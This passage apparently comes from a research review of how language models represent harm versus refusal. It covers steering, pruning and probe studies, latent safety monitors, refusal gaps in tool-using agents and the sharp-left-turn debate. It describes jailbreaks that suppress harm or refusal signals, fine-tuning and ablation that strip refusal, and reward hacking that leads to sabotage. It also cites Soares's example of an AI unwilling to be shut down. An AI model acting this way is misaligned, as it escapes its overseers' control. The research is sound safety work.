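The next test used the models' mistakes. At each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. They scored each new request by its cosine similarity to the first average minus its cosine similarity to the second. For example, similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 give a score of +0.2, which means the request is closer to the refused harmful group.

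At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered fell mostly nearer the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused fell nearer the harmless group. Both results reversed at the last template token, though in Llama 2 the reversal appeared only in later layers. So the first position mainly reflects whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it. Of the positions tested near the end of the prompt, only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in all three models.

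Over-refusal can therefore occur even when the model represents a request as harmless. Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, a question about finance. Such refusals are compatible with the large gradient kernel that Lu and colleagues found between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, because the kernel adds up contributions from many tokens and layers. Two requests can differ in the harm signal and still be similar enough in other ways for refusal to spread between them.

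### Steering each signal separately

Zhao and colleagues obtained a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised refusal to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction raised refusal much less, so a stronger harm signal doesn't always lead to refusal.

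To separate the two effects, they added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmless request should get a "No", which resembles a refusal. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many replies to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

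This is causal evidence that the directions have different effects, though the comparison was not fully matched. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the input tokens, including the template. Part of the difference may therefore come from where they added each direction.

Models may also not represent harm as a single property. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction changed all the model's harm judgements on hate, harassment and violence requests to "No". Subtracting the adult content direction also changed all of them, but subtracting the political campaigning direction changed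 only 32%. A new kind of harm could therefore fail to produce the signal that refusal training used, even in English.

### How fine-tuning affects the two links

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, it began to answer other harmful requests. Its harmfulness scores for those requests hardly changed. A refusal direction also remained. To find it, they took the average activation at the last template token for harmful requests the model now answered and subtracted the average for harmless requests. Adding this difference still made the model refuse harmless requests, though slightly less effectively after more training. The fine-tuning had mostly broken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, which fits the proposal by Guo and colleagues about fine-tuning on harmless data.

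Safety training seems to build much of that link. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared stages of Olmo 3's training. Directions that separate moral from neutral text formed early. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, their cosine similarity to their final pretrained form was already 0.87, and the similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions was 0.76. The direction that separated refused from answered requests in the finished model had a similarity of only 0.155 to its counterpart in the pretrained model. Unrelated directions with matching statistics would rarely exceed about half that value.

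A new refusal direction is consistent with the similarity claim. In the worked kernel example, too, training creates the connection between harm and refusal, and only the similarity between requests has to exist before training. The moral directions overlap only partly with the harm signal, so they are indirect evidence of that similarity.

Which representation leads to refusal also varies between models. In Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs. Copying 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. The harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests that refusal in Olmo 3 depends little on moral information beyond harm, although the uncertainty interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

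In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on judgement. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Ablating the refusal direction also reduced Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions did not reduce it. Recognition and refusal are therefore less separate in this model.

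### Parameters needed to write a harmful answer

A model that fails to refuse must still be able to write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters this requires. For each parameter W, they computed

W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on harmful answers. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about minus this amount, so a large negative score means that the parameter helps to produce the answers. They set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This pruning removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

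| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99%, 100% | 99%, 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmless | 98%, 68% | 100%, 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6, 4.2 | 5.0, 3.9 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 85%, 99% | 100%, 100% |

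The researchers supplied the opening words of the answer for every measure except refusal. Without those words, the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. The parameters needed to write harmful answers are thus largely separate from those needed to recognize harm. After pruning, however, Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests harmful and refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, both up from 2%.

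Removing parameters chosen from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, including hate speech. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the ability to give harmful answers, so the pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. The same parameters do not explain emergent misalignment, since removing them before fine-tuning on bad advice did not prevent broad misalignment. Removing a different small set, chosen from models trained on bad advice, did reduce it.

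Pruning for refusal instead of harmful answers gave a less clear-cut result. One method cut Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 4%, but it also cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen labelled harmful from 99% to 63%. Such side effects are evidence against the two links being fully independent.

Orgad and colleagues argue that safety training makes harmful generation more separable from other abilities. In Olmo 3, they measured how much pruning could reduce harmful answers while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. The reduction was 37% in the base model, 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after DPO. But it had already reached 70% by the last stage of pretraining, so safety training can't be the only cause. When refusal was also disabled, the reduction was 39% after supervised fine-tuning and 83% after DPO, which is better evidence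 that preference training changed more than refusal.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Zhao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families and extended this work to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The separation varied by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

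They also examined three jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal. At layer 27, asking the model to play an unrestricted character left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Hiding the request in code suppressed both signals. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal and activated the refusal signal, but the model complied anyway, so a refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Once the model was writing its answer, the harm signal was strong for the character and rewording attacks and weaker for the code attack.

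Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models so that harmful requests activated both directions, in the prompt and in the answer. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, and over-refusal did not increase. This supports strengthening the link. However, the training also included ordinary refusal examples, which may account for some of the gain.

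Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can form or fail at more points. Reblitz-Richardson found a clear harm signal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, and the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to the later refusal direction. The researcher could still change the model's response by writing the start of its reasoning. An argument that a harmless request was harmful led the model to refuse in all seven cases, and an argument that a harmful request was acceptable led it to comply in six of ten.

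Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, likewise found that fixing the chain of thought made the final decision much less variable. Ablating refusal directions increased compliance less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and it damaged general abilities.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate, at each token, how likely several poorly aligned reasoning models were to refuse. The score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end it. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The probe was trained to distinguish refusals of one set of harmful requests from ordinary answers in a set of harmless chats, so its high scores during reasoning might reflect harm more than an intention to refuse. Disabling a small set of attention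 heads that lowered the score reduced attack success rates to below 10%, which is stronger evidence that refusal was being suppressed.

Models can also respond less safely when they have to infer a harmful request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models responded safely to 100% of harmful requests stated outright, but to only 52% to 60% when they had to piece the request together from separate statements. With 64,000 tokens of other text in the prompt, the rates were 95% for stated requests and an average of 42% for inferred ones. These figures alone don't show whether the models missed the harm or inferred it and answered anyway.

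### What probes and steering can miss

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, or learn a different property that happens to accompany harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests using the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy exceeded 98% on new requests from the training datasets but ranged from 0% to 43% on other harmful datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B recognized only 0.4% of the harmful requests in a standard test set.

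One test of what the probes had learned replaced the harmful content of requests but kept their structure, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make a bomb. The probes still labelled most of these harmless versions harmful. Rephrasing the harmless versions restored most of the accuracy, so the probes had relied heavily on the form of the requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

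These failures don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. If harmful and harmless training requests differ in phrasing, a probe can reach high accuracy from phrasing alone, whether or not the activations also represent harm. Still, the failures mean that accurate probing on one pair of datasets is weak evidence for the first link. Zhao and colleagues provide a better test by using harmless requests with alarming words, which would fall in the wrong group if sorted by vocabulary alone.

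Steering tests whether a direction can change behaviour, but it can push activations far outside their normal range. In the earlier numerical example, the average harmful request had a harmfulness score of 6.4. Adding 10v to the request that scored 3.6 would give 13.6, more than twice that average. The model's response to such an activation might be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests.

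Adding a large vector may also change a model's behaviour regardless of the vector's direction. Reblitz-Richardson first found that adding the harm direction to Llama 3.1 8B changed 23% of its harm judgements. In a later test that controlled the length of the added vector and included random directions for comparison, the harm direction changed none. A similar experiment on Qwen2.5-14B changed 33%, so the study's causal evidence comes from that model.

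*Minionese* (2026) cites work in which families of directions could control refusal, so finding one effective direction doesn't rule out others, and ablating it may leave them intact. Similarly, Orgad and colleagues note that their pruning experiments show which parameters are necessary for harmful answers but not which are sufficient, since a model reduced to those parameters alone would not work.

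Pruning can also remove a model's ability to express a judgement but leave the judgement intact. After Orgad and colleagues removed parameters associated with detecting harm from Qwen2.5-14B, the model answered "no" whenever they asked whether a request was harmful, yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests. The model may have lost the ability to answer "yes". It also answered "no" for every harmless request, and its average score on a group of reasoning tests, some with yes-or-no questions, fell from 66% to 51%. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that refusal can happen without the harm signal.

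### Monitors that read the harm signal

If a model represents harm in requests that it goes on to answer, a monitor could use that signal to block them. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which uses the harmfulness score at the last token of the request, averaged over layers. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and it runs during the model's normal processing. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, on requests that each chat model had handled wrongly. The table gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard's second.

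| Requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimized suffix | 100%, 100% | 91%, 99% | 100%, 98% |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 42%, 0% | 65%, 7% | 75%, 18% |
| Jailbreaks with a prompt template | 100%, 76% | 100%, 50% | 54%, 91% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 100%, 84% | 79%, 50% | 92%, 50% |
| Plain harmful requests that it answered | 94%, 46% | 59%, 37% | 55%, 59% |

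Persuasion was the hardest jailbreak for Latent Guard to detect in Llama 2 and Llama 3, because it sometimes suppressed the harm signal as well as refusal.

Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar kinds of text. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions detected only 34% and 32% of unsafe messages, compared with 47% for Llama Guard. The Llama 2 version detected 73% but recognized only 35% of the safe messages. On another moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version detected 20% to 51% of unsafe text, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples (such as 50) from the relevant category raised this to 83% to 95%. How well this kind of monitor generalizes therefore depends on how closely new harms resemble those in its reference examples.

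### Where a similarity score comes from

Two inputs can have similar representations at one layer or token but different ones at the layer or token that determines the answer. For example, a harmful request that the model answers resembles refused requests at the request's last token, but not at the last token of the chat template. Cosine similarity at the request's last token would therefore suggest that refusal training should generalize to this request, while similarity at the last template token would reflect that it did not.

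The measured similarity between harm and refusal directions also depends on how each direction is computed. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the request and the refusal direction at a later position. The similarity was 0.98 when both directions came from the request's last token, because the data used to compute them overlapped, and 0.49 when the refusal direction came from the model's reasoning. The last two figures also use standardized activations, so the three aren't strictly comparable, but reporting only one could make harm and refusal seem almost unrelated or almost identical.

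In reasoning models, the best position for predicting refusal changes again. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared activations in four models between responses that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance. The two groups were well separated at the first generated token and at the end, but less so in the middle of the reasoning. The first word itself may be much less informative. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), the late layers favour openings such as "Okay" over refusal words at the start of reasoning, whether or not the model later refuses. Lu and colleagues' shortcut of analysing only the first token of an answer would not work for such models.

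Researchers who report a similarity score should also state the layer and token position it was measured at and the property it is meant to predict. Only a few layers may matter for refusal. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning refusal parameters in just five to seven consecutive layers had nearly the same effect as pruning them throughout the model.

For Yoruba, this means measuring harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. If the harm score is low compared with English, the model has little representation of harm in Yoruba for training on English refusals to build on. If the harm score is high and only the refusal score is low, the model represents the harm, and further training could focus on connecting that representation to refusal.

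## Safety training in chat tested on tool-using tasks

A translated request usually calls for the same kind of answer as the original, but a request to an agent with tools can call for a different kind of output even when its wording is unchanged. If the request involves fraud, for example, the model writes a tool call, a short structured command that other software carries out, instead of explaining how to commit the fraud. Refusal training mostly teaches models what to write to a user, so it can prevent harmful tool calls only if its effects spread to them.

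### Early comparisons

For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks for agents, such as finding someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and ordering one by email. Leading models carried out many of these tasks without a jailbreak. The researchers suggested that safety training may not fully transfer to agents.

*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) reports that the unmodified model refused all 28 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it completed 18 of the tasks and refused only 7. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, cite a study in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that the model refused in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the wording may account for part of that difference.

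### Training in one format and testing in another

These comparisons used finished models, whose safety training may have included some tool use. Experiments that control the training are more informative. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described one in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating could earn a reward. The model learned to cheat and also became broadly misaligned, even attempting sabotage as a coding agent.

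The model then received ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (inoculation).

Similarity could explain this result in two ways. Agentic tasks may be too unlike chat for the safety training to reach them, or they may be so similar to the programming tasks that the harmful training affected them most. The second possibility resembles a result from Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed insecure code with good chat data and found misalignment that stayed hidden except in certain contexts.

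Harm from fine-tuning can also be strongest in the training format when no tools are involved. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. Despite the paper's title, they tested the model on ordinary questions rather than tool use. On a misalignment scale of 0 to 100, it scored 71 on unrelated questions about images and 41 on questions without images. Further training on harmless image data from another subject lowered the score on image questions only to 41.

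The scores average the worst of three answers to each question, so they make typical behaviour look worse than it was, although averages over all three answers showed the same trends. The two sets also contained different questions, and some of the gap may come from differences in how much room the questions left for a harmful answer.

The effects of refusal training on written answers can carry over to tool calls, but in the fine-tuning experiment by Nawal and colleagues, many harmful calls remained even in the three models that kept using tools for harmless requests. After training, Llama 3.1 8B still made calls for about 51% of harmful requests, Hermes 3 for 30% and Mistral Nemo for 28%, calculated by subtracting the improvements from the original rates.

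### The same requests with and without tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, moved from chat to tool use in steps to find out which part of the change in format matters. They gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, first as ordinary chat and then with a system prompt that encouraged tool use but offered no tools. Next they made the tools visible but told the models to answer in words, and finally they told the models to use the tools. The table shows how often the models refused, and its last column gives the cosine similarity between the harmfulness directions computed for chat and for tool use.

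| Model | Chat | Tools visible, answer in words | Told to use tools | Similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% | 0.47 |
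| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 0.25 |

The system prompt alone changed the refusal rate by only −2 to +8 percentage points. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in every model. In chat, the researchers used a classifier to detect refusals, but with tools they checked whether the model had called the tool needed for the harmful task. The third column therefore reflects models that made the call despite a prompt to answer in words. This check would miss a harmful written answer, so the true refusal rate in that condition may be even lower.

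Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected patient data or supplying a fake approval. The last column again compares the directions for chat and tool use.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Similarity of directions |
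|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 0.80 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 0.39 |

A refusal in chat was a poor predictor of whether the model would act safely on the matching request with tools. Qwen3-14B made unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat almost as often as on harmful requests in general.

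A model can refuse in words and still make the harmful tool call. Nawal and colleagues found a written refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of harmful calls. Cartagena and Teixeira found this combination in all six leading models they tested in February 2026, and it occurred in 219 cases where the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized. However, they scored the model's last message, so some of those refusals may have come after the model saw what the tool returned.

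A low rate of harmful calls doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral 7B called the web-retrieval tool for only 8% of the harmful requests, but when it made no call, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5% of the time. Command R, which has the lowest rates in the table above, also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests.

### Similarity between the chat and tool versions

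The cosine similarities in the two tables offer little support for the explanation by similarity. If low similarity between the formats were the main reason for lost refusals, models with less similar directions should lose more refusals. Among the eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between similarity and lost refusal is close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B have the same similarity, but the refusal rate fell by 84 percentage points in Llama and 27 in Gemma. Among the five models in the other study, the correlation between similarity and unsafe calls on requests refused in chat is also close to zero.

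This is a weak test of the similarity claim, because the models differ in their safety training and in how readily they use tools, while the claim concerns which inputs given training affects within one model. Both studies also measured similarity in finished chat models, mostly in late layers, and compared directions rather than the gradients of matching requests. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the directions for chat and tool use diverged gradually with depth, so earlier layers may represent the chat and tool-use versions of a request more similarly.

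The same study gives better evidence about where refusal fails. A harmfulness direction computed from chat still separated harmful from harmless tool requests, with scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (0.5 is chance), so the models still represented harm when tools were available. But they needed a stronger harm signal before they refused. In chat, the signal level at which a model refused half the time was below that of every harmful request in five of the eight models. With tools, this level was within the range of the harmful requests in all eight, so requests with weaker signals often led to a tool call.

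The worked kernel example produces the same pattern. After training on harmful English chat alone, harm, English and the chat format each add up to 4/3 to a refusal score that starts at −2. If h is the harm value, an English chat message scores

−2 + 4/3 + 4/3 + (4/3)h

which is positive even when h is zero. An English tool request doesn't get the 4/3 from the chat format, so its score is positive only if h is above 0.5. Refusal training that relies partly on the chat format would therefore raise the level of harm needed for refusal with tools, even if the model represented harm equally well in both formats.

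Refusals with tools should also be easier to overturn, because their scores are closer to zero. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this with an automated attack that searches for small prompt changes to stop the model refusing. They used only requests that a model refused in both formats. In Qwen3-32B, the attack succeeded within 40 search steps on 92% of the tool versions and 8% of the chat versions. It succeeded more often with tools than in chat in all seven models they attacked.

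Both results would also follow if having a tool available increased the model's tendency to make a call by the same amount for every input, so they are consistent with the similarity account but don't confirm it. Rodríguez and colleagues say their experiments don't establish whether the gap comes from pretraining, safety training, training in tool use or some combination.

Gupta and colleagues tried to close the gap between chat and tool use by changing activations. In four of their five models, activation along a direction associated with refusal was lower with tools than in chat, and in all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the chat value prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other models. It did so mostly by stopping the models from calling any tool, and at least 80% of the calls they still made were unsafe.

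The direction may explain so little because it doesn't represent refusal cleanly. The researchers obtained it by comparing harmful and harmless requests, but ablating it in chat increased Qwen3's refusals of harmful requests from 78% to 94%. Nawal and colleagues steered models along a direction computed from written refusals. Compared with steering along a random direction, this reduced harmful tool calls by 71 percentage points in Mistral Nemo but increased them by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The link between written refusal and tool calls therefore varies between models, although Nawal and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each model.

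### Long contexts, instructions and training data

Tool outputs can fill an agent's context before it answers, which may weaken the influence of the original request. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 11 models that accept images. The models could zoom in on an image, read the text in it, label its contents or analyse it with code. The final output was a written answer with or without tools, so the need to produce a harmful tool call can't explain any difference in refusals.

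With tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 20.8% to 25.5% in Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% in GPT-5.4. These increases are much smaller than most of the losses that Rodríguez and colleagues found, although the models and requests differed.

Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, even for requests that the same model refused without tools. But a model already likely to comply may also make more calls, so Takehi and colleagues tested their explanation by repeating the original request and image just before the final answer. This reduced failures by 7.6%, which supports the explanation, although repeating a harmful request might make refusal more likely in ordinary chat too. The tools' output seemed to matter little. When the zoom tool secretly returned the original image,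 the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool.

System prompt instructions affect some models more than others. Cartagena and Teixeira added either a safety reminder or encouragement to use tools to the system prompt. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of interactions with the reminder, 31% with neither addition and 16% with the encouragement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 95%, 80% and 74%. The prompt with neither addition still told the models to use the available tools to help the user, which already gave them a reason not to refuse.

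With the reminder, a model can often avoid a harmful call that it would otherwise make, so its usual failure can't come entirely from an inability to recognize the harm. However, the reminder doesn't remove the gap. Gupta and colleagues found that a similar instruction lowered the rate of unsafe calls on requests refused in chat from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3.

Missing training data is harder to separate from low similarity as an explanation. If safety training contains no tool calls, its effect on them depends entirely on what they share with chat, so a lack of data matters most where similarity is low. More varied safety training succeeded in the Anthropic experiment, but that fits both explanations. Training in tool use could also weaken refusal directly by teaching the model to begin its response with a call. Training on harmless lists weakened refusal in a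 similar way in the experiments by He and colleagues.

Repeating the fine-tuning experiment by Nawal and colleagues on a model with no earlier safety training could help to separate these causes. Researchers would first measure the gradient kernel between the written refusals and each harmful tool request, and would keep the instructions and context length constant. If similarity explains the gap, the training should prevent more harmful calls on requests with a larger kernel. Low similarity would not explain harmful calls that persist where the kernel is large and favours refusal.

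## The dispute over what similarity guarantees in new situations

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have argued about whether good behaviour will carry over to situations that nobody can test yet, such as those that only a far more capable model will face. Some expect it to, because the new situations will share features with the training data. Others expect those features to stop being a reliable guide. In this debate, capabilities are what a model can do, and alignment is whether it acts as people intend.

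### The case that alignment generalizes

Pope (2023) made the claim closest to the kernel result in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He wrote that the first-order effect of training a model to do X in circumstance Y is to make similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. He was discussing the risk that AI systems refining their own training data would gradually drift away from human values. He thought this risk was manageable, but added that second-order effects may be less predictable, especially when future models train on the outputs of current ones.

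Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose argued in the essay "AI is easy to control" that models can easily learn human values. In a critical reply, *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, Samin (2023) quotes their reasoning that these values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. Pope and Belrose added that an AI that learns morality first will want to stay moral as it becomes more powerful.

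In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) argued that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, and that models learn values largely as a by-product of training on text in which people constantly discuss them. As evidence, he noted that a reward model often needs only a small network, or even one linear layer, on top of a language model's internal states.

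A linear layer scores an activation much as a harmfulness direction does, so this shows that the information is easy to extract from familiar inputs, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained harmfulness probes that were accurate on familiar datasets but did badly on others. Millidge himself warns that a model trained to maximize a reward model's score could find answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

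### The case that it fails

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that AI systems will at some point start to work well in domains far beyond their training, a change he called a sharp left turn, and that their alignment will not keep up. In his invented example, a company trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain "operator" characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI's skills work in new domains, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

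Soares's reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing pulls as strongly towards the goals developers want. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's similar argument that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at goals that match the intended ones only in the cases tested.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at Goodfire AI, illustrates the difference. A model might learn from flawed data that answers to logarithm problems usually start with a 2. If it uses such an answer to model a bridge, the results will be wrong, and it can trace and correct the error. A model might also learn to be nice and to make people dependent on it. Making people dependent doesn't cause any calculation to fail, so the model may never correct that habit.

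Soares also compares AI training to human evolution. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to reproduction, but people who understand this still use contraception. Pope replies that modern humans are not a trained system moved to a new environment, because each person learns from scratch in their own surroundings. According to a reader's summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also argues that evolution could not make early humans want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas language models do learn concepts of human values. In kernel terms, those concepts are features that training can use but may not.

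### Six premises

To reach the hopeful conclusion from similarity, one needs roughly these premises:

1. A small training step on one input changes the output on another in proportion to their gradient kernel. This is mathematical, for plain gradient descent.
2. The kernel measured before fine-tuning stays accurate throughout it. This is empirical. Malladi and colleagues found it roughly true for just over half of their classification tasks, but the evidence for refusal training is indirect.
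3. The model represents the property that matters, such as harm, in much the same way across situations. This is empirical, with mixed results. Aziz and colleagues could detect harm in low-resource languages, but some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal.
4. Training ties good behaviour mainly to that property and not to others that accompany it in the training data. This is empirical and sometimes false, since He and colleagues weakened refusal by training on harmless lists.
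5. New situations that share the property call for the same response. This is assumed.
6. Later training preserves the property and its link to behaviour. This is an assumption about future systems. In current models it often fails, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal.

Pope's claim about similar circumstances follows from the first premise only if "similar" means that the kernel between two inputs is large and positive. The claim is then true, but a developer can't learn from it which inputs are similar. If "similar" has its everyday meaning, the claim is an empirical generalization with exceptions. For example, Ren, Deng and colleagues found that training on maths problems damaged a model's multiple-choice answers most when the two tasks had the same format.

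### When the new input is dissimilar

If an input has a kernel of zero with every training example, fine-tuning doesn't change the model's behaviour on that input. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar pattern. Midtraining adds documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, here ones about aligned or misaligned AI. The choice of documents affected alignment on tests close to the training data, but this effect shrank on more distant tests. On chat and agent tests, one model scored about the same with either kind of document.

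Pope and Belrose argue that training would remove even hidden bad behaviour. If an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, they write, gradient descent would take apart the circuitry involved and reuse it to improve performance (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*). But plain gradient descent never changes a parameter whose gradient is zero on every training input, even if it affects behaviour on other inputs. The argument therefore works only if the circuitry also affects the training loss, or could do so after a small change. This is plausible for a model that reuses most of its parameters, but the kernel result doesn't guarantee it.

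Millidge suggests treating anything uncertain as bad in unfamiliar cases. This would be a sensible rule for refusal, but models don't follow it by default, as GPT-4o mini's failures in Yoruba show. Developers would have to make the caution generalize to unfamiliar inputs too.

A more practical remedy is to train on more varied situations, as *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes. The essay notes that both the size and the kind of difference between a new situation and the training data matter. Anthropic's experiment with a model that had learned to cheat supports this approach, because more varied safety training worked where chat-style training had not.

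Soares doubts that developers can ever cover the most important cases. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), he argues that an AI could tell a simulated opportunity to escape human control from a real one, so good behaviour in the simulation might not carry over.

However, a model can distinguish two situations and still behave the same way in both. Multilingual models can presumably tell Spanish from English, but when Li, Yong and Bach used English prompts to train such models to be less toxic, the models also produced less toxic text in Spanish. The distinction becomes dangerous if training teaches the model to behave differently in the two situations, as happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good chat data. Training only on good behaviour in simulations would not teach such a difference, but training that rewards different behaviour in tests and in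 real use could.

### When a similar input needs a different response

Two inputs can share the features that training used and still need opposite answers. Over-refusal is a mild example. Soares worries about the reverse case, in which a model learned to act on something that matched good behaviour during training but no longer does.

He distinguishes knowing what people want, which he expects of any capable AI, from caring about it. An AI might care about things that "line up with what we want in narrow training regimes" but not elsewhere. In a limited parallel from refusal research, Zhao and colleagues found that models can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The third premise can therefore be true while the fourth is false.

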